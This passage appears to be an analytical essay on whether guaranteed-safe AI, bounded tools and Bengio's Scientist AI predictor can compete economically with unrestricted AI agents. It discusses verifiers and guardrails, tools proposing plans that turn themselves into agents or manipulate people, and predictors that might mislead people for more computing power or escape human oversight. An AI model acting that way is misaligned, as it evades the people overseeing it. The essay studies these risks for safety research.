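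A stronger reply is that the world model can be incomplete if, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, it covers a set of possible behaviours. Such a model takes less one-off work to write and is more likely to be right. The drawback is that the wider the set, the fewer actions the verifier can prove safe, which narrows the system's scope. If the model only limits next week's demand for a drug to between zero and ten times the usual amount, no order can be proven to avoid both a shortage and a large amount of expired stock.

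The plan by Tegmark and Omohundro to extract a network's algorithm might avoid part of the problem. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark, who is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes what he calls a toy example. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn it into an ordinary Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. If the method worked for larger networks, developers could use machine learning to discover a procedure and then sell it as verified software. But the proof relied on a known definition of correct addition, and the method does not supply a definition of a correct drug order.

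The sceptics seem right about open-ended settings such as the human body, and the advocates seem right about settings that engineers built to follow known rules. Power grids and warehouses fall between the two. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified tools, but considers it uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI. Tegmark would make general AI without quantitative safety bounds illegal, as the law already does for selling drugs without them. Verified systems would then avoid a competition that Hatfield-Dodds expects them to lose.

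### The British attempt to go beyond software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme in 2024 to test whether guaranteed-safe AI could earn money in the physical world. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann directs it.

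The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only within verified limits. ARIA meant to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning, and invited companies to build gatekeeper products for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The aim was partly political. If AI with guarantees could produce economic value, governments might agree that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

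ARIA has since given up much of this plan. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, explained in May 2026 that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA redirected the £18 million to open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled the planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity its main area of application.

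The economic aims are still large. Ammann writes of annual benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds from uses such as balancing the electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. These are hopes for mature products. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come afterwards, from other people using the tools. In an earlier project close to the hospital example, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically and looked for places where AI with guarantees would be useful.

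The tools are meant to make the one-off work cheaper for everyone. Ammann wants a common modelling language that can describe continuous physical processes, random events and neural networks together, and compares it to the relational model of 1970, on which the SQL database industry was built. With such a language, one company could reuse another's model of a pump or a power line as part of its own, and each new world model would cost less than the one before.

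ARIA's stated reason for changing course was the speed of its competitors, not a discovery that models of physical systems are impossible to build. A halt would remove that pressure, so the change is weaker evidence against guaranteed-safe AI than it may look. But the programme also shows that without a halt, such work narrows to the area where proofs are already easy to produce.

### Checking actions and refusing some of them

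A proof about a finished program does not have to be repeated each time the program runs. An AI that meets new situations every day needs a guarantee that covers those situations too, and the developer can provide one in two ways. The first is to prove in advance that the AI will stay within its limits in every situation the world model allows, which makes most of the cost a one-off. The second is to let an unverified AI propose actions and have the verifier check each one before it is taken, so the customer has to pay for a proof and wait for it every time. A minute's wait is acceptable for a weekly drug order but too long for a car that needs to brake. By Leike's measure of the alignment tax, a system that uses as much computing power to prove an action safe as to choose it has a tax of 100%.

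Certificates can reduce the running cost. Ammann describes a certificate as a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number, much like energy, to every state of a machine. If the number falls whenever the machine moves, the machine must eventually settle down. AI can search for such a function, and a small, trusted program then confirms that it has the required property. Some running cost remains because Ammann's design includes a monitor that compares incoming observations with the world model. The guarantee is worth little once the two no longer match.

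Lost scope is harder to price. Suppose the hospital places 1,000 orders a day, the verified system refuses 3% of them, and a pharmacist needs ten minutes to handle each refusal. That takes five hours of pharmacist time a day, which the general agent does not require. The refusals would probably also cluster. A world model is least detailed about rare events, so the system would refuse the most orders during an epidemic or after a factory fire, when the pharmacists were busiest.

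Better engineering can shrink this loss but perhaps never remove it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a result of this kind from three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may always reply "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

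Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties.

The proof adapts an argument by Alan Turing. It uses an AI that judges whether computer programs always finish, and a program G that queries the AI about G itself. G runs forever if the AI answers that G finishes, and finishes at once if the AI gives any other answer. An accurate AI therefore cannot answer that G finishes, because giving that answer would make it false. It gives some other answer, so G finishes. Anyone who trusts the AI can follow this reasoning to prove that G finishes, which the AI itself can never state. This simple version assumes that the AI always replies eventually, but the full proof for this task does not.

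Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to searching large networks. They also cover whether a program ever enters a harmful state, which is the question closest to a safety verifier's work. If the verifier always finishes, does no harm itself, and is accurate and trusted, there is some program that people can prove harmless but the verifier cannot clear. Training a new verifier to recognise that program does not help, because someone can write another program that the new verifier cannot clear. The same limit applies to a system that only has to state probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. There is a program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, but the system always abstains on it.

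The theorem has little direct bearing on the market. It concerns the worst case, and a system fails the human-level test if it misses a single problem. The problems in the proofs also refer to the AI that has to solve them, unlike drug orders. Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system limited by the theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, though they suspect that self-reference will be less far-fetched once AI systems are general. For instance, a verifier might have to approve software that consults the same verifier. The theorem does show that a fully general system must lose some scope, but the amount that matters to a buyer depends on gaps in the world model and on how long the verifier may search. The theorem doesn't apply to an unrestricted agent, because nobody requires such an agent to be accurate.

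### Renewal: a fixed delay or a slower pace

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a verifier can check a single fixed version of a general AI system, but that it is mathematically impossible for any algorithm to extend the guarantee to whatever changes the system makes to itself. Using a second general AI as the verifier raises the same problem about the second one. A developer could still freeze a version, verify it, sell it and then start on the next. But the argument implies that a general guaranteed-safe system could not rewrite itself freely while in use and keep its guarantee, whereas an unrestricted agent may improve itself overnight.

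Developers can avoid some of the work of renewing a guarantee by verifying what the AI produces rather than the AI itself. In the example of translating C into Rust, the verifier checks each translated program, so the developer can switch to a better language model without proving anything about it. Verifying each program then becomes a running cost. Developers can also reuse material, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect. The processor description that Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote for Signal will also work for other software, and a good model of a warehouse should outlast several versions of the AI that runs the warehouse.

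Verification also takes time, and the effect on competitiveness depends on whether it delays each version or slows down the whole sequence. Suppose that rivals double in efficiency every eight months, in line with the estimate Carlsmith uses, and that each version of the guaranteed-safe system needs a four-month check. If the developer builds the next version during the check, every version reaches customers four months late. Rivals then stay ahead by a constant factor of 2^(4/8), or about 1.4, so the safer system always needs about 40% more computing power for the same work.

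Suppose the developer cannot start on the next version until the check is finished, perhaps because the results determine the design. Each doubling then takes twelve months, eight for development and four for checking. After *t* months the rivals are ahead by a factor of 2^(t/8 − t/12), or 2^(t/24).

| Time since the limits lifted | Rivals' lead with a fixed four-month delay | Rivals' lead if the safe system doubles every 12 months |
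|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 years | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 32 times |

Suppose one developer has a constant 40% penalty in computing power, while another has a gap that doubles every two years. After a year they look equally competitive, but the second developer keeps falling further behind. A hospital might well accept the constant penalty in return for a guarantee, although the guarantee has other drawbacks too. The growing gap will eventually outweigh any fixed advantage the guarantee brings.

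A fixed delay for verification leaves a system further behind when the field moves faster. A four-month delay would put it behind by a factor of about 1.3 at the 2.1-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, and by a factor of nearly 4 at the highest rate that Barnett reports, 60-fold a year. The delay may also grow, since a more capable system with a wider range of tasks could take longer to verify.

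AI can shorten the check when the work is finding proofs. If the check took two weeks, as experience with software suggests it might, a rival that doubles every eight months would gain only about 4%. But some renewals need fresh evidence about the world. If a hospital has to watch a new dosing system for six months before anyone can trust the updated world model, a faster prover will not shorten the wait, and by the end of it rivals will be ahead by a factor of about 1.7.

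## Why might agents outperform tools?

A developer can sell a tool without a safety proof because a person checks each answer before acting on it. The buyer has to pay that person and wait for the check, as the hospital does with the pharmacist who signs the adviser's orders. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents partly because people are slow and expensive. Gwern also argues that a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more than one that cannot, so agents will eventually give better answers as well as act faster.

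### The cost of a person in the loop

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up more of the total time, so further improvements to the fast part achieve less. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time a task takes today, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. The whole task then runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast, which cannot exceed 1/*h* however fast the AI becomes. The limit is 5 times the current speed if people account for 20% of the time, and 20 times if they account for 5%. Gwern gives the example of a high-frequency trading firm in which a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. While the overseer remains, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

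An agent that also does the person's part at the higher speed does the whole task *s* times faster. It is therefore 1 − *h* + *hs* times as fast as a person using the tool, and this ratio keeps growing as the AI speeds up.

| People's share of the time | Tool's speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Agent's lead | Tool's speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 5.5 times | 2.0 times | 50.5 times |
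| 20% | 3.6 times | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 20.8 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 1.45 times | 16.8 times | 5.95 times |

A tool that needs people for only 5% of the work looks competitive in the early years after a halt, but much less so once AI is 100 times faster.

The formula gives the time one task takes, not how much a firm can produce. A hospital can hire more pharmacists to work in parallel, so most buyers would notice the difference in their wage bills rather than in delays. At one minute per signature, 1,000 orders a day take almost 17 hours of pharmacist time, even if the drafts are free.

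Developers of tools can reduce the human share by asking for approval less often. The pharmacist might approve a plan for the week instead of each order. If that cuts the human share from 20% to 5%, the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 20 times. But the system then acts on its own between approvals, and someone who approves a week of orders at once is less likely to notice a bad one.

People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where each player works with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern reports that from around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing opening moves. Chess is a favourable case for agents, though, because the program has all the relevant information. A pharmacist, by contrast, may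 know that a ward is about to close before anyone has entered this in a computer.

Taking people out of the loop has its own risks. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a firm with many people in the loop could not have traded profitably, and without them it is hard to intervene in time. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that every copy of an agent fails at once may slow adoption, but expects the pressure to use agents to persist.

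### Choosing data, experiments and computations

Drug testing illustrates the intelligence argument. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose at which a drug works, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and each test shows only whether one dose works. If they test doses at random, they need something like a thousand tests to find the threshold to within one unit. A system that chooses each dose itself can start in the middle and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about ten tests. For an acceptable error of ε, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and the gain would be smaller in noisy real experiments.

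Similar choices arise at every stage of building and running an AI. A network can decide which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question and which examples to learn from next. It can also help design its successor. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. According to Gwern, that made it about as good as a professional, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself and reaching positions that the human games did not contain. A fixed record is even more limiting for a robot arm. Random movements almost never end in a successful grip, so a program that only studies a record of them has almost no successes to learn from.

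Gwern also argues that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and just give its answer, and it does better where acting helps. This is correct about performance, but it leaves out what the agent costs to train, what it breaks while learning and who pays for the damage.

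A larger problem is that the intelligence argument has more to do with how developers will train AI than with what they will sell. Gwern's idea of agency is much broader than Karnofsky's. It includes a network that decides where to look in an image, which Karnofsky would call a tool because it hands its answer to a person. A developer can also use an agent in the laboratory to choose data and run experiments, then sell the resulting predictor as a tool. The argument applies to the product itself when the system has to learn on the job, as in negotiating with an unfamiliar supplier. A tool could suggest each move, but it would have to wait for a person to make the move and report what happened.

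If a halt also bans research on agents, tool developers lose one of the best ways to improve their tools.

### When the best plan is to make the tool an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a related conclusion in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). He supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. If the hospital asks its adviser for the cheapest way to prevent drug shortages, the correct answer may be to let the adviser place the orders.

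A less explicit plan might copy the tool's software into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends. To produce such a plan, the tool only has to rank plans by how well they work; it doesn't have to want anything.

In the comments on the post, critics replied that people can ask a limited question and have the tool stop once it has answered. Asking Google Maps for a route, for example, does not produce a proposal to put Google Maps in charge of the car. Armstrong answered that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can still suggest one that makes it an agent. He granted that the argument is certain only in a toy setting and that the real question is how far it generalises. It seems to apply to tools that plan broadly and can take their own abilities into account, and hardly at all to a route finder.

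People can also refuse such a plan. However, *Tools versus agents*, an earlier post on the same site, raises the possibility that a tool that predicts how people will react to its options might end up offering one they cannot resist. Even without manipulation, if the tool's prediction that an agent would prevent shortages more cheaply is correct, a hospital that refuses the plan spends more every month than a competitor that accepts it.

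### Bounded services and narrow systems

The most developed alternative is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that many bounded AI services could together do what people expect from a general agent. Each service does one kind of task with limited resources and then stops. One might forecast demand, another might translate contracts, and others would develop new services when a new task came up. Together, the services could do almost anything without any of them pursuing long-term goals. Gwern summarizes this as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

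The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to an earlier version of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes. He argued that a modern economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before their software was ready. Services that build other services weaken this objection considerably. A halt would too, because it would give developers many years to write the missing software.

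A harder question for Drexler's model is who connects the services. If a purchasing manager takes the forecast, passes it to a negotiating service and then approves the order, a person is again the bottleneck. If a program connects them and has standing permission to spend money, the collection behaves like an agent, even though each part is bounded. It may still be a safer agent than a single large network, because people can inspect what passes between the parts and limit each part's budget. Drexler's model therefore works best for stable routines, where people can set the sequence of services in advance, and less well when each step depends on an unexpected result from the previous one. Drexler does not dismiss the danger from agents, and wrote in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that its importance is "assumed, not debated".

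Narrow systems have already had great successes. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining a shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The conditions were unusually good, because many scientists wanted the answer to the same well-defined question and decades of laboratory work had produced the structures from which AlphaFold learned. A tool can be the best product available for a problem with these features.

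But a general agent that designs drugs could use AlphaFold too, by sending it a protein sequence and using the predicted structure in the next step. Any tool developed during a halt and sold openly could become a component of an agent once the halt ends. An excellent tool for one job can therefore keep its customers without making tools in general more competitive with agents.

### When the delay lies elsewhere

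Amdahl's law also limits the agent's advantage, because laboratories, regulators and customers can slow an agent down as much as a tool. Suppose that 90% of drug development time goes to laboratory work, clinical trials and official review, 5% to analysis that AI can do, and 5% to human decisions. An infinitely fast tool would eliminate the analysis time, leaving 95% of the original total, while an infinitely fast agent would also eliminate the decision time, leaving 90%. The agent would finish only about 5% sooner, and many companies would accept that delay to keep people in charge of the decisions.

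This reply depends on what causes the delay. An agent can do little to speed up cells that take days to grow or a trial that must follow patients for a year. Other delays come from waiting for busy people, such as the technician who sets up an experiment in the morning or the clerk who prepares the regulator's forms. An agent with access to a robotic laboratory could run experiments overnight, and it could draft and submit the forms itself. Tools should therefore compete best where physics, biology or law limits how fast work can go, and worst in software, finance and administration, where almost every step is a decision or a message.

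### Autonomy and stronger models in 2025 and 2026

AI agents now do long pieces of work alone, but their models have also improved a great deal, so it is hard to tell how much autonomy itself contributes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024. The length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has recently been doubling about every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what the evaluation group METR could measure. The models worked on their own in all of these tests, so the improvement came from better models and the software around them, not from greater autonomy. The improvement did make autonomy more valuable, because there is no point in leaving a model to work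 overnight if it usually fails at long tasks.

The best evidence for autonomy itself comes from mathematical proof. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries ran to about 180 million lines. A person approving one line every ten seconds would need about 250 working years, so no one could have approved each step, however good the model was. The project succeeded because a proof checker approved the steps while people chose what to prove. The result should carry over to other work that a program can check reliably, which includes much of mathematics and some software but not a hospital's drug orders.

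For ordinary software work, the evidence is weaker. METR ran trials that compared how long developers took on tasks with and without AI. Early-2025 models had not made them faster, but newer ones seem to, according to METR (2026). In the later trial, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. METR thinks the speed-up is likely larger than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

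Even a perfect trial of this kind would only compare AI with no AI. To measure what autonomy adds, researchers would have to give one model the same tasks twice, once with a person approving each step and once without. The developers who run several agents at once offer a hint of what autonomy adds, since they can hardly be approving every step each agent takes.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The increase reflects both stronger models and Anthropic letting them do more.

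Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's ability. It tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is advice, so a tool could offer the same improvement. Better judgement probably explains some of the rise in the research that Claude leads, and Anthropic's willingness to let Claude act on that judgement explains the rest. Nobody has published figures that separate the two effects.

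METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to assess the overall effect on the company's progress. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

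Under Amdahl's law, fast enough AI could double the pace of a process even if people took up almost half of the original time, so the doubling does not show that Anthropic needed agents. A tenfold acceleration, however, would be impossible if people took up more than 10% of that time. Anthropic may be getting closer to the limit that human work sets, since The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck there. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

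The intelligence argument also has some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at about the time when companies started to rely more on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a separate analysis, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as others on three of four measures combined, while the fourth showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, longer computation and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so it is hard to say which one mattered. The gains fit Gwern's claim that learning by trial and reward makes AI more capable, but they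 do not show that customers have to buy an agent to benefit, because people can also use a reasoning model as a chatbot that only answers questions.

### How users turn tools into agents

A buyer who wants an agent may be able to build one from a tool. A short program can send the tool a goal, request the next step, carry it out, report the result and repeat. The program supplies the memory, outside access and permission to act, so the combination is an agent even though the tool itself has not changed.

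In the hospital this could happen gradually. After the adviser has drafted orders for a few months without a mistake, the IT department writes a script that signs any order below £500. The limit goes up during a staff shortage and never comes down. One reader of Armstrong's post asked how to keep people from making a tool more agent-like when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time.

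Programmers have moved toward agents on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) found in its March economic report that coding tasks were still shifting from assisted work in its chat application to automated workflows, which customers build by connecting their own software to Claude. According to Anthropic's later study of coding sessions, the share of software projects on GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. AI developers encourage the shift because users want agents and investors are excited about them, as noted in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

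A tool can also become more like an agent without any new software. Gwern describes American drone operators whose workload was slowly turning them into rubber stamps, and drivers who follow their navigation system so faithfully that they lose the ability to question it. Google Maps may no longer be clearly a tool. Google probably runs constant experiments to increase use of the app, and millions of drivers carry out its suggestions and send back data on the results. Gwern calls it a possible "secret agent" that acts through the drivers.

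A supplier that runs a tool on its own servers can resist this drift, for example by requiring a named person to log in for each question or by capping the number of questions per hour. But these limits leave people with a larger share of the work, which reduces the speed-up the tool can offer. A customer with its own copy of the weights can remove these limits.

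## Can an honest predictor without goals compete with agents?

Most of today's tools are general models that their developers could just as well deploy as agents. Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a model that would have no goals of its own, however people used it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most cited living scientist, originated the design and launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the design as an alternative to the general agents leading companies are building. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then made a mathematical case for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

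### What the predictor learns

An ordinary language model first learns to continue a text as a person would, and further training rewards it for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. In the first, the model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and the second favours whatever wins approval.

Scientist AI would instead take a context *x* and a statement *y* and return a single number, Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. For the hospital, *x* might describe its stocks and suppliers, and *y* might be "the hospital will run out of insulin in March".

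Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, defines the probabilities the predictor should give. Developers start from a prior, P₀, which assigns probabilities to all possible causal explanations of the world and favours short ones. Updating the prior on a fixed dataset D gives the posterior, P(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D). No computer can calculate this exactly for so many explanations, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

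Most of the dataset is text that people wrote, and much of it is false or biased. Before training, a program therefore puts every item into one of two forms, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Proofs, direct measurements and the outputs of computer programs go in as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a source made a claim at a particular time. The Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true statement about what the society's website said in 2025.

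The network then learns to explain why people made these claims. A second component, the Explainer, generates explanations in ordinary language, one of which must be that the claim is true, and the network gives each a probability. A single fact can explain thousands of records from people who never met, so explanations based on facts should fit the data with fewer assumptions than a separate story for each speaker. Once the network is trained, a user can ask a question in the factual form and get an estimate of what is true, rather than an imitation of what somebody would say.

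When there is little evidence, the probability should stay well away from 0 and 1. Bengio also wants the system to give a confidence interval for its estimate. Nobody knows yet whether the hospital will run out of insulin, but the statement "the posterior probability of a shortage is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false, because the prior and the data determine that probability. The network can therefore learn such statements in the same way as mathematical facts.

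Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the resulting honesty is one-sided. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) With enough data and computing power, people could trust the network's confident answers, but it might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. Such answers limit what a buyer can use the predictor for, much as refusals limit the use of a verified system.

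### Why its designers expect no goals to arise

A predictor can have goals too. If developers rewarded it for accurate forecasts after its release, it could do better by making the world easier to predict, or by misleading people into giving it more computing power. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this with a condition they call consequence invariance. The network would train only on a fixed dataset, and developers could never choose one version of it over another because of what its answers caused, or might cause, in the world. The network may predict the effects of its own answers, including harmful ones, but training does not reward it for bringing them about. In the formal version, swapping future events that are equally likely under the prior must not change how training treats a network.

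Some forecasts change what they forecast. Suppose that publishing a 5% risk of an insulin shortage keeps everyone calm and the risk stays at 5%, while publishing a 90% risk makes hospitals hoard insulin and raises the risk to 90%. Either forecast would be correct, so whoever chooses between them is also choosing how likely the shortage is. In Scientist AI, the scaffold, which is ordinary program code outside the network, makes this choice using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful answer.

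### The 2026 safety result

Even without any push towards danger, training might produce a dangerous network by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. The designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail, which is the same network answering questions about harm, withholds any answer that it expects to make H much more likely. The network counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers. (The log-odds of an event with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).)

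Now compare networks that have about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of error before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training:

Probability that the network is dangerous ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is difficult.

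The argument about R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a neural network acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. It would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction to let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in a neural network are rarely independent. If the network wrongly classified a certain kind of flattery as harmless, for instance, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not rely on independence, so the example does little to help estimate the real R.

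C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous networks. It could still favour them by coincidence, and the theorem assumes a limit on this effect. Nobody can yet calculate C or R. Researchers could show R is large by finding many dangerous networks at one level of error, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

The safety case also requires that the prior and the data not favour harmful outcomes, and that even a perfect copy of the posterior be safe behind the guardrail. The second condition might not hold if the data leave out a hazard. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hostile inputs, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of the predictor.

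For these reasons, Scientist AI does not yet offer the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues describe. No verifier examines the finished system, and the hospital could not give its insurer a number. However, the designers can describe H in ordinary language. Bengio considers it essentially impossible to write a formula for harm wherever people are involved, and progress in producing proofs has not made this part of guaranteed-safe AI easier. Scientist AI would consider several readings of the description and become more cautious if one of them looked hazardous.

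### What LawZero has tested

LawZero has published no experiment that bears on competitiveness, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments. An experiment on LawZero's research page found that existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers blanked out or added noise to part of their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy, but these were ordinary language models.

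Bengio described two planned comparisons in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours in April 2026. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new method and measure whether the model becomes less deceptive without losing ability. The second is much cheaper, but the mathematical case for the method doesn't apply to it because that case requires training from scratch. LawZero has also found that most of the open models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after even a little extra training of any kind, which makes it hard to tell whether the new method itself reduces ability. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had tuned them to those benchmarks.

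LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) asserts that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, since the same training target serves both, but it does not imply that the predictor can match an agent on price or range of tasks.

Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power. Its reasoning would consist of separate statements that the network has to check against one another, and understanding causes should help it in unfamiliar situations. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if this were true, the companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. These arguments don't settle the question,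 because the comparison between the two kinds of model is still missing.

### Three products and their safety taxes

LawZero proposes using the predictor as a scientific assistant, as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and eventually as the core of a safe agent. The table gives rough estimates of what each use would cost compared with an ordinary system.

| Use | Extra computing power | Work lost to refusals | Loss of reinforcement learning |
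|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assistant | Perhaps dozens of evaluations per answer | Questions answered "unknown" | Possibly weaker reasoning |
| Guardrail | Up to about 100% | Useful actions that look too risky | None for the agent it checks |
| Safe agent | Checks on every action | Useful actions, and plans it is unsure about | Probably the largest cost |

The scientific assistant would generate hypotheses and estimate how likely each one is. For a hard question, the Explainer samples several sets of statements and the network averages over them. Ten sets of five statements take about 60 evaluations, 50 for the statements and ten for the conclusion, while a quick answer takes one. The disadvantage against ordinary reasoning models is smaller than that, because they also compute at length before they answer.

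The assistant could also gain some of the advantage that Gwern says agents get from choosing their own experiments. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment yields one bit of information when they predict different results and none when they predict the same result. The assistant could rank a thousand experiments this way and leave a person to run the best one. However, the network would not permanently learn from the result until developers retrained it, and the buyer would still pay for the person.

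A guardrail is easier to sell, because customers can keep the agents they already have. For each proposed action, it estimates the probability of harm with and without the action, and rejects the action if it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would reject a drug order that raises the risk of serious harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because that adds 0.69 to the log-odds. It would allow an order that raises the risk from 10% to 11%, which adds ten times as much probability but only 0.11 to the log-odds. The rule therefore tolerates larger increases in risk when the risk is already high than when it starts low, which may be the opposite of what an intensive-care ward needs.

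Small risks can also add up over many actions, so Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the actions. If the hospital places 1,000 orders a day and divides a year's budget equally, each order gets 1/365,000 of the budget, and the guardrail would probably reject many sensible orders. Letting the system divide the budget unevenly might avoid this, but the paper leaves the design of such a budget to future work.

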